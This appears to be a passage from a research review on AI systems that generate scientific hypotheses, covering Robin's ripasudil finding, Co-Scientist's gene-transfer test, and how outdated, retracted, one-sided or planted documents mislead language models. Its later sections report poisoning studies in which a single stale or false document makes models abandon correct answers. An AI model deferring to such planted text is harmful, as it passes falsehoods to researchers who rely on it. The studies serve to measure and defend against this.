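Moussa and colleagues tested ScholarEval on 117 ideas in artificial intelligence, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology, using 1,076 points that human reviewers had made about them, such as that a study of visual attention lacked a neutral condition for comparison. ScholarEval's reviews covered more of these points than any rival system's, and over 20% more than OpenAI's Deep Research. In a separate study, 18 experts also found its reviews more useful than Deep Research's. Neither result shows that ScholarEval judges novelty correctly, because the points cover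 soundness as well as contribution, and a review scores by mentioning them.

*ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes OpenNovelty, which has produced novelty reports with supporting evidence for more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions. Researchers had already written up the work in those submissions, as they had the 117 ideas in the ScholarEval test. Moussa and colleagues built ScholarEval mainly for machine-written ideas, but found that detailed expert reviews of those ideas would cost too much to collect.

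## Hypotheses that were tested in the laboratory

A novelty check compares an idea with papers, so a false idea can pass it easily. On 19 May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two systems whose ideas had been tested in experiments. They are Co-Scientist, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as a partner that generates, debates and refines hypotheses, and Robin, from the nonprofit research laboratory FutureHouse. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both groups present only biological results and that most of the hypotheses take the simple form "this drug will work for that disease".

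### Robin and dry macular degeneration

Robin looks for new uses for existing drugs. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, uses dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks the protein BRAF, to illustrate why the literature might help. Researchers understood the drug's action well by 2010, but learned only in 2020, from a mass screening experiment, that it could also protect hearing. That effect follows directly from blocking BRAF, so in principle someone could have predicted it from the literature.

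The team applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin started from the name of the disease and worked like this:

1. It wrote general questions about the disease. Crow, an agent that writes short literature summaries, answered them, and the search covered 151 papers.
2. Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and Crow described a laboratory test for each. A language model compared the ten reports in pairs. The winner was to help the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, to swallow and digest waste, a process called phagocytosis.
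3. Crow reviewed about 400 more papers, and Robin proposed 30 drugs.
4. Falcon, an agent that writes longer reports, set out the case for each drug and its possible drawbacks.
5. The judge compared the drugs in pairs, and the researchers tested the top five.

Crow and Falcon are built on PaperQA2, which reads full papers, and can also use clinical trial reports and a database of drug targets. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hypotheses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them. Both models are well over a year old.

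Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, of which the judge saw 300, chosen at random. To turn the results into a ranking, the software gave each drug a strength s and assumed that

P(drug i beats drug j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A drug with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The software finds the strengths that best fit the results, so it can rank two drugs that were never compared directly.

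On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, against about 3.3 for a random choice. Some of this agreement was built in, because the team had another model write the judge's instructions from the experts' own comparisons. The judge gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The first round tested only the top five drugs, so it can't show whether the ranking did better than choosing five at random.

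### What the experiments measured

The researchers exposed a line of human retinal pigment cells to each drug for an hour, then added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them into an acidic compartment. They measured the glow three hours later. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, the waste that retinal pigment cells normally clear away, but beads were easier to get.

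In the first round, Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme rho kinase (ROCK), increased phagocytosis. Robin then recommended measuring which genes the treated cells had switched on. The most interesting was ABCA1, whose activity had tripled. It encodes a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

The team tested ten more drugs in a second round. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Finch, Robin's data analysis agent, calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human scientist analysed the same experiment and got 1.75-fold. The preprint mentions only one extra step in the human analysis, subtracting background light, and the background was minimal, so this doesn't explain the fourfold difference. The drug increased phagocytosis in these cells in both analyses, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

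It is also unclear whether ripasudil is the better of the two ROCK inhibitors. Ghareeb and colleagues tested each drug at the highest concentration they found in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. They say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

The *Nature* version adds validation in primary human retinal cells, according to *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), a note on the paper's publication. Primary cells come straight from human tissue, so they are a better model than a laboratory cell line. The researchers say the treatments would still have to pass preclinical tests and clinical trials, Nature Asia (2026) reports. The preprint's abstract made a stronger claim, announcing "a novel treatment" for the disease based on bead experiments in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people using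 such systems can make this mistake, taking a hypothesis that is ready for experiment for a broader discovery.

### Was ripasudil a new idea?

The preprint says that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, in The Scientist, reports that after the work came out, scientists discussed earlier proposals to use ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. The Robin team replied that those proposals concerned the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow into the retina, and that the difference matters because patients with the dry form lack effective treatments. The preprint had already acknowledged the proposals for the wet form. It claims that Robin was first to propose these drugs for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis.

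The effect had also been published already. When Ghareeb and colleagues looked for the origin of the Y-27632 suggestion, they found a single paper in Robin's search results, which showed that the drug helps human donor retinal cells that are poor at phagocytosis. They cite that same paper, along with two others, as evidence that phagocytosis declines with age and declines further in macular degeneration. Swanson had to join two sets of papers that never mentioned each other, but Robin may have found most of both halves of its hypothesis in one paper. Ripasudil was then a short step, since it belongs to the same class of drug and is already used in the eye.

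The critics seem to me to be right about the ingredients and the authors right about the combination. The novelty is fairly modest, but useful if the drug turns out to help patients.

 

### How DNA islands spread between species

According to Levey, in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Co-Scientist can draw on web search, research papers, databases, specialised AI systems and private documents that users upload. Its agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament with Elo ratings, the scoring method that the Chain of Ideas study used. The system then refines the hypotheses and repeats the process.

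Google's collaborators tested the AI co-scientist's proposals in three areas, including acute myeloid leukaemia and liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Some of the existing drugs it proposed for leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in culture, at concentrations that would be realistic in patients. Acting on some of the targets it proposed for liver fibrosis reduced scarring in organoids, which are small lumps of tissue grown from human liver cells. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that the researchers gave the system a single prompt for the liver fibrosis study.

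The third test is the most informative about the role of literature, because the scientists already knew the answer. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study how bacteria exchange DNA. Bacteriophages (phages) are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that fits only certain bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which use phages to travel from cell to cell. One family of these islands, the cf-PICIs, makes its own small heads but no tails. The cf-PICIs occur in many bacterial species, which is puzzling if a phage tail normally fits only a few.

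The laboratories had found that bursting cells release heads without tails. Outside the cell, the heads pick up spare tails from different phages, and the tail determines which species the island can enter next. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés says that the team missed this for years because everyone assumed that a cell releases only complete particles. When an island packaged its DNA well but never transferred, the team blamed the receiving bacteria and tried one strain after another.

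The team had kept the finding secret because of a planned patent. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Co-Scientist received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. The references included a 2023 paper in which the team reported that these islands take tails from phages. At that time, the team thought the tails had to come from a phage infecting the same cell.

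| Part of the answer | Status before the test | What Co-Scientist produced |
|---|---|---|
| The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter | Known for decades | Relied on it |
| Separately made heads and tails can join in a test tube | Known for 50 years or more | No mechanism for joining |
| cf-PICIs use phage tails | The team's 2023 paper | Relied on it |
| One head can use tails from different phages, which opens up new species | Unpublished | Proposed it |
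| Two proteins, the adapter and the connector, decide which tails fit | Known to the team | Suggested studying them |
| Heads leave the cell without tails and find them outside | Unpublished | Missed it |

Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the system ranked the matching hypothesis first. Penadés says the reply was "crap" when the team asked in a second round how the particles would form.

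So the system had to make one inference, that because these islands borrow tails and live in many species, they borrow many kinds of tail. This inference may even have been easier for a system that overlooked the supposed limit to a single cell. Penadés agrees that Co-Scientist was mostly "connecting the dots" and calls the problem an ideal test case because all the pieces were already there. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, isn't surprised that an AI can combine existing information, and told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper".

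Penadés argues in the system's defence that the experts also had the pieces available and hadn't connected them. He thinks it succeeded because it didn't share their bias. But another of his tests counts against that explanation. He asked why plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass around, rarely carry the short sequences that would let phages transport them. His laboratory's unpublished answer is that plasmids do better if they don't move too much. Most papers treat plasmids as selfish, spreading as far as they can, and most of Co-Scientist's hypotheses followed that view and were clever but wrong. The system apparently has the biases of whatever it reads, and on the first question these happened to be less harmful than the experts' own.

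The team's control experiments had already ruled out one of the remaining hypotheses about the islands, that the heads might enter bacteria without any tail. Another was that the islands might travel by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. Neither Penadés nor Costa, a specialist in conjugation, had considered this, and their laboratories have begun to investigate it. It is arguably the more valuable result, since nobody knew the answer in advance.

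### Why a confirmed hypothesis doesn't vindicate the search

A successful experiment gives little evidence about which part of a system led to the correct hypothesis. Robin combined literature search, a language model that had probably been trained on many of the same papers, a tournament, and human choices about what to test and how. Co-Scientist had all of these plus a reference list that experts had compiled, so people had already done a good part of the retrieval. Scientists who knew the answer also supplied the question, which may therefore have contained hints, the same problem as in the rediscovery tests in chemistry.

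The number of hits is also hard to interpret because the experiment had no comparison group of drugs picked by a simpler method. Robin's team tested 15 candidates over two rounds. If one in ten plausible drugs would increase phagocytosis in the bead test, 15 picked at random would include at least one hit 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The real proportion could be much lower, which would make Robin's result more impressive.

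The published tests covered here, including the Robin preprint's main results, don't compare either system with a version of itself that has search turned off. For the island question, the Imperial team gave other AI systems the same input as Co-Scientist, and none reached the right answer. One proposed that the islands use a single tail that fits several species, which would apply equally to other islands. Another found the team's own preprint after it went online and still didn't give the answer, which suggests that finding the right paper isn't enough. However, the systems differed in their models and ranking as well as their searches, so the comparison can't isolate what search contributed.

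Jansen and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues compared versions with and without literature, but none based the comparison on experiments.

Kosmos, a later system from the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific, alternates between reading papers and analysing data for hours, then writes a report. In an evaluation its developers published in November 2025, scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on literature, but only 57.9% for those that synthesised the two. A hypothesis is a kind of synthesis, so a system can report papers fairly well and still be unreliable at generating hypotheses.

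The missing comparison for Robin would be inexpensive to start because the first steps need no laboratory. FutureHouse could run o4-mini a hundred times on the same disease with Crow and Falcon turned off, and count how often a ROCK inhibitor appears among the 30 drugs. It could then turn the search back on but remove the one paper behind the Y-27632 suggestion. If ROCK inhibitors kept appearing without any search, the model probably knew enough already. If they disappeared when only that paper was removed, there would be much stronger evidence that the search led to the discovery. Finding out whether the two lists of drugs differ in quality would require laboratory tests of both, ideally with the experimenter blinded to which list each drug came from.

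## Outdated, retracted and one-sided literature

A literature search can mislead even when no one has planted a false document. Robin found its first ROCK inhibitor in a single paper, and laboratory tests supported the lead. The same search would have been just as likely to return that paper if later work had refuted it, if the journal had retracted it, or if several other laboratories had tried the same thing, seen no effect and published nothing.

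### Old papers that nobody withdrew

A paper becomes outdated when something replaces what it recommends. In machine learning this can happen within months. An agent that reads a 2023 paper may propose a way to improve scores on a benchmark that current models have already solved, or a fix for a method the field has dropped. The cutoff dates in backtests don't prevent this, because they only exclude papers that are too new.

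Ranking by citations makes the problem worse because it favours older papers. Language models have a similar bias when they pick references themselves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 and deleted the sentences containing citations. Six models then wrote replacements and named as many real papers as the original had cited. The papers the models chose had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. In sentences contrasting the paper with rival work, where human authors cite their newest sources, the models' choices were also 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human ones.

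*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which the models also preferred highly cited papers but favoured recent ones. The evidence that models prefer highly cited papers therefore looks fairly solid, and stronger than the evidence that they prefer old ones.

A model that receives an outdated document tends to repeat its claims. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice had changed. One was the routine use of beta-blockers after heart attacks that leave the heart pumping normally. They counted an answer as poisoned only if the model answered correctly without documents and incorrectly after receiving one outdated document.

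With a neutral prompt, a Qwen model abandoned 37% of its correct answers after reading a conflicting document, and a Llama model abandoned 30%. These figures rose to 75% and 66% when the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge. The models were following instructions in that case, but hypothesis generators are often given similar instructions to base their ideas on the supplied papers. Better models are also affected. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

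The four open models that Ahmed and colleagues tested in all the fields followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time. They could use retrieved text but were poor at recognising when not to.

### Dates and labels

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether showing models each document's date keeps them from following outdated advice. In 50 of their cases, they changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, so that the same advice was still valid in one version and out of date in the other. The models barely changed their answers. But when the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

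Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found much the same with corrections to European Union law. Gracia gave five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time. This was an easy test because the label nearly gives the answer away, but a search system could supply the same label whenever it has a record that one paper corrects another.

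Trusting the newest document is not a safe substitute. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about fast-changing facts. The best, GPT-5.4 with web search, answered 70.1% correctly. The two leading models made errors mainly because conflicting pages misled them after they had found the right evidence.

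Always choosing the newest page works well on older tests because nearly all the misleading pages in them predate the correct one. Real searches also return newer pages that answer a slightly different question or republish old claims, as when a 2026 review repeats a claim from 2012 without checking it.

Re-ranking search results by recency as well as relevance brings a modest gain. Ahmed and colleagues found that it cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the list.

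Re-ranking can also make retrieval worse. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tried to predict which papers a review article would cite. Its recency score was −log(y + 1), where y is the paper's age in years relative to the review, so a new paper scores 0 and a ten-year-old one about −2.4 with natural logarithms. Adding either this score or citation counts to the ranking generally made the search find fewer of the papers the review cited. One likely reason is that reviews deliberately cite foundational work.

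For hypothesis generation, a blanket age limit would probably do even more harm. A measurement of blood viscosity in Raynaud's patients is still valid after ten years, while a claim that one method beats all others may be outdated after one. It would make more sense to set a strict date limit for papers that supply the benchmark, the rival methods and the open problem, and no limit for papers that supply inspirations. This is an extrapolation from question-answering tests, since none of these studies had models propose hypotheses from outdated papers.

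### Models rarely know about retractions

A journal may retract (publicly withdraw) a paper whose findings are correct, for example because they were plagiarised. Gracia examined the recorded reasons for about 12,650 retractions, many of which had more than one. Errors or unreliable results were among the reasons for 27%, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review for 22%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and fabricated or falsified data for 7%. Dropping every retracted paper is still a sensible default for a hypothesis generator, because a plagiarised or duplicated finding will usually appear in another paper.

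Language models are poor at recognising retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had drawn a lot of attention online. All had been retracted before October 2023, well before the models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B answered that 82% had not been retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%. All three models were wrong about 125 of the articles.

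When a model did recognise a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong. Gemma attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to fabricated data and poor reproducibility, but the official notice concerned the measurements, the data processing and the origin of the materials.

These were well-known cases, so results for obscure papers would probably be worse. But the prompt told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many answers said that the text didn't mention a retraction, so the models may not have used all the relevant information from their training. The models also had no web access. False alarms were rare, with 28 in almost 49,000 answers about valid papers.

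Models can't reliably pick out unsound papers by reading them either. Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained clear errors. Depending on the model and the journal, the models answered yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that in an earlier study, Thelwall's team had ChatGPT assess 217 articles that were retracted or under suspicion, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the problem.

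Retracted work also enters models through training. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of 145 of these papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. Turning off retrieval would therefore not protect a hypothesis generator from retracted findings.

### Chatbots and research tools

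In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. Together, the chatbots used 84 of the articles in their answers, though each chatbot alone used fewer.

| Chatbot | Answers based on a retracted article | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 28 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 37 |
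| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek together used 84 different retracted articles (74 + 69 − 59), since ChatGPT and Grok had 59 in common and ChatGPT had also used DeepSeek's only one. This figure overstates the problem, because each question had the form "Which study concludes that…?", so the retracted article was the correct answer. The real fault is that 38% of ChatGPT's answers based on retracted articles, and 54% of Grok's, gave no warning. DeepSeek's low count is not evidence of caution, since it invented references in 82 of its answers.

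*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) comes closer to what a hypothesis generator does, because some of its questions only asked for an overview of a topic or a list of relevant articles. It tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five questions correctly for eight of the articles. The three tools aimed at researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. In response to the topic questions, SciSpace presented 8 of the 15 retracted articles without a warning, and Microsoft Copilot presented 2. One possible reason is that some research tools search their own stored databases, which may not be updated when a journal retracts a paper.

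In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, beSpacific reports. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17. These counts don't distinguish tools that endorse a paper from tools that mention its retraction. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested tools with a well-publicised retracted paper and found that Ai2 ScholarQA was among those that could flag it.

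### Looking papers up in a retraction database

A more reliable method is to look up every paper in a list of retractions before the model reads it:

1. The software takes the paper's DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles have.
2. It searches for the DOI in the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs, distributes.
3. If the paper has no DOI, the software compares its title and year with those in the database.
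4. If it finds a match, it removes the paper or passes it on with a warning and the reason for the retraction.

Some indexes already flag most retracted papers. Gracia picked 400 retracted papers at random and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. OpenAlex listed 397 and flagged 392 as retracted. Matching by title and year is less exact, but 145 of 150 checked matches were correct.

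A lookup can only find retractions that have already happened. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* discusses a 2021 paper on tamoxifen and brain metastases that the journal retracted in May 2025. For four years no lookup would have caught it, and a system that copied its corpus in April 2025 would treat the paper as sound until someone repeated the check. Tay points out that users also upload their own PDFs, and a copy saved before the retraction has no warning on it. Incorrect citations, like those that Hell and colleagues found, can also prevent a match.

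Papers that build on retracted work are harder to catch. In Gracia's sample, 53% of the retracted papers had at least one citation from work published a year or more after the retraction. Gracia's reader confirmed 24 such citations in the text of the citing papers. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results. The reading failed its own quality check, so these cases don't give a reliable rate, but they show how a hypothesis can include a retracted finding taken from a paper that passes every lookup.

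Retracted claims can also persist in condensed forms of the literature, such as knowledge graphs. If a system extracted a triple such as (drug X, blocks, protein Y) from a paper that was later retracted, the triple stays in the graph after the paper is removed. The software can delete it only if each triple has a link to its source, and it should keep the triple if another sound paper supports it.

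The model in *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) uses a biomedical paper's title and abstract, along with the standing of its authors, institutions and journal, to predict whether it will be retracted. It reached an average F1 score of 76 out of 100, but between a fifth and two-fifths of the papers in each test set were retracted, far more than in a normal search. If one paper in 500 deserved retraction, a set of 100,000 would contain 200 such papers. A detector that caught 75% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of sound papers would flag 150 bad papers and 4,990 good ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be right. Chen and colleagues found that details about authors and journals improved the predictions but introduced bias, which could count against less established researchers. Such a tool might help an editor decide what to read closely, but it shouldn't remove papers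 from a corpus automatically.

### Scoring the use of retracted work

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for systems that cite papers in support of their claims:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If a system gives 40 supporting citations and two of them are to retracted papers that it doesn't flag, the score is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. Flagging one of the two would raise it to 0.975. If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is set to 1, so a system that cites nothing gets a perfect score.

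A score of 0.95 is poor, because Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly would often score about 0.998. The score's bigger weakness is that it counts all citations equally. Robin read about 400 papers while looking for drugs, and its Y-27632 suggestion came from one of them. If a journal had retracted that paper and the other 399 were sound supporting citations, R would still be 0.9975, although the suggestion would have lost its basis. A better score for hypothesis generators would weight each citation by its influence on the idea, perhaps with the Nuremberg researchers' attribution method.

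### The null result gap

Many null results, which come from studies that looked for an effect and did not find it, never reach a journal. Chauhan cites an analysis of social science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Published null results can also be hard to find, because authors often leave negative findings out of the title, abstract and keywords, which are the only parts of a paper that many hypothesis generators use.

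Chauhan defines the null result gap, Δ, as a difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(the literature presents a published hypothesis as successful) − P(a published hypothesis is true or replicates)

Chauhan assumes that the psychology literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful. A large project that repeated 100 studies got the original result in about 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points.

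The psychology figure is rough, since the 92% is an assumption and one failed replication does not prove a hypothesis false. The name is also slightly misleading, because the gap reflects every reason published claims fail, including small samples and flexible analysis as well as missing null results. But even if only 70% of hypotheses appeared successful, the gap would be 0.34, so the literature would still look much more reliable than it is.

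Chauhan illustrates the danger with ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily reduces it. Early experiments supported the idea, but a large 2016 replication across many laboratories found little evidence for it. Suppose somebody asks an AI system in 2026 for ways to improve self-control. If the search returns only the early experiments and the reviews based on them, the model can write a fluent proposal for "AI-optimised ego-depletion interventions" with many real references and without inventing anything. A judge may then reward the proposal for its novelty and its many citations.

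This is a thought experiment, not a test of a real system. Ego depletion is one of the easier cases, because the failed replication is well known and a current model has probably learned about it in training. Retrieval could still do harm, since models in the stale-document experiments often gave up a correct answer when an older document contradicted it. The worst case is an effect that several laboratories failed to find without publishing their results, because neither the model's training nor a search would reveal the failures.

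### Does a pipeline double the distortion?

Chauhan argues that an AI system makes the gap worse at three stages. The search favours positive papers, the model writes them up too confidently, and the automated judge prefers confident, positive claims. Each stage gets a multiplier, and their product is the amplification index:

A = 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan chose these multipliers without measuring them in any system. The 1.4 for retrieval loosely reflects the 40-point difference in publication rates, but that difference arises before any search begins. The 1.2 for judging is based partly on evidence that language models favour whichever answer they see first, a bias unrelated to whether a result is positive. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index cannot represent a stage that reduces the distortion, such as a search for failed replications.

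The number also can't be the factor by which the psychology gap grows. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 0.56 can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.56, or about 1.79. Chauhan multiplies the gap by all three factors and gets 1.22, but explains that this index is not a probability and that its value indicates a saturated system. Lower multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 give a product of 1.52, which Chauhan takes as a sign that the conclusion does not depend on the exact values. The conclusion does depend on the assumption that all three stages act in the same direction.

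That assumption is plausible, and an experiment could test it. Researchers could build a corpus in which 60% of the papers on each question report an effect, then run a system's usual searches on it. If 75% of the retrieved papers reported an effect, the multiplier for retrieval would be 1.25 on that measure. They could then check whether the proposals and the judge's scores moved further in the same direction.

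### Hypotheses of no effect

Even with a balanced corpus, models might still avoid negative hypotheses. "Fish oil does not help patients with secondary Raynaud's" is a null hypothesis worth testing, because the benefit in primary Raynaud's gives a reason to expect an effect. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models propose such hypotheses. A language model extracted the scientific puzzle, its context and the authors' hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Then 26 models received only the puzzle and context, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

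Human authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so less often. The models were more likely than usual to propose one when the authors had, but in 90.6% of those cases no model did. Research agents with live web search also rarely proposed one. Even when given each paper's introduction, the models still proposed null hypotheses less often than the authors did.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours the authors, who may have seen preliminary results before stating their hypotheses. The cause is also uncertain. It could be training data full of positive findings or training models to please users, but versions not trained to please users did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

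Automated judges don't make up for this. Scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the language models that Bao and colleagues used as judges scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Such a judge would probably give a weak proposal about ego depletion a respectable score.

Bao and colleagues also looked for a wider effect in 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts without any null statement fell until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose afterwards. The timing suggests that AI use may have contributed, but the study doesn't identify which authors used AI, and changes in research topics or methods could also explain the rise.

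### Searching for contrary evidence

The easiest remedy is to search for evidence against each hypothesis as well as for it. After proposing that fish oil delays Raynaud's attacks, an agent could run queries such as "fish oil Raynaud's no effect" and "fish oil Raynaud's replication". It could also look up newer papers that cite its main sources and check whether any disagree. The search loop of Si and colleagues cannot take that last step, but ScholarEval's soundness review does something similar.

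Searching for contrary papers is useless if later stages discard them, as might happen under the Creative AI Researcher's scoring instructions, so a system would need to reserve places for them in the prompt, for instance two out of every ten. Extra searching by itself seems to change little. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, it still wrote fewer critical citations than human authors. Requiring at least one null hypothesis in each batch might help, although nobody in these studies tested it. Standard backtests could make this requirement look like a mistake, as they did for the contradiction-based hypotheses of Tao and colleagues.

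Retrieval cannot find studies that were never written up, so Chauhan proposes databases of null results that software can search and that record each study's hypothesis, protocol, outcome, effect size, confidence interval and source. Chauhan also suggests that developers publish the share of null or failed results in their corpus, so that reviewers can see how one-sided the corpus is.

Laboratories would have to spend time recording their failures for little credit, which is much the same reason the papers are missing now. A failure is also ambiguous, because the hypothesis may be wrong or the experiment may have been too small to show anything. A system can use the confidence interval to help tell these cases apart. Suppose a small trial estimates that fish oil makes the time to an attack between 10 minutes shorter and 25 minutes longer. The hypothesis is still open, and a larger trial could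 be worth running. If a large trial narrows the range to between 2 minutes shorter and 2 minutes longer, the system should propose something else.

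## False and planted sources

Software can look up retracted papers in a database, but a false document that nobody has retracted won't be listed there. A system can check such a document only against what the model learned in training and the other search results.

### When a source contradicts the model

A retrieved text can contradict the model's parametric knowledge or another retrieved text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds that a model's own knowledge can be inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer.

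Studies appear to disagree about whether models follow a false passage or their own knowledge. In a 2021 study, researchers replaced a name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In 2024, another team gave models fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer, and the models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which compares several such studies, attributes the gap to the quality of the false evidence. A false scientific paper will usually be fluent and include supporting detail, so the 96% figure is probably the better guide.

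False documents can mislead strong models, as outdated ones can. GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when it also received highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that the effect of a conflict depends on the task, for example whether a model only has to extract an answer from the text or must combine the text with what it knows, as hypothesis generation requires.

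*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. This may protect a hypothesis generator from some false papers, but could also make it ignore true corrections.

### One false summary among true records

*DRNoise* (2026) measures how much a single false document harms a research agent. The agent has to work out the answers to 100 questions from ordinary business records because no document states them. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to match supplier codes to names, check expiry dates and compare scheduled arrivals with actual ones. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer.

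The researchers ran each question with and without one extra false document, such as a short trade-magazine review that names the wrong supplier. The last column of the table shows how often the model switched to the false answer on questions it answered correctly without the false document.

| Model | Correct without false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
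| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

With a false document present, the accuracy of four models fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. The accuracy of a fifth model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 7 points, but it answered only 13% of the questions correctly without the document. A different research agent, MiroFlow, also became less accurate, falling from 70% to 22% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are no longer their developers' best models, so current systems may do better.

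In all 100 GPT-5.4 runs with the false document, the agent also retrieved at least one true record, so a lack of true records does not explain the failures. The agent usually stopped searching once it had a ready-made answer. It made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16 runs instead of 45.

### Finding the refutation and using it

The DRNoise researchers split the risk of a false answer into two parts:

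d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here d is the probability that the agent gives the false answer, and r is the probability that it retrieves records refuting that answer before it stops. The agent gives the false answer with probability δ₀ if it has not retrieved such records and δ₁ if it has.

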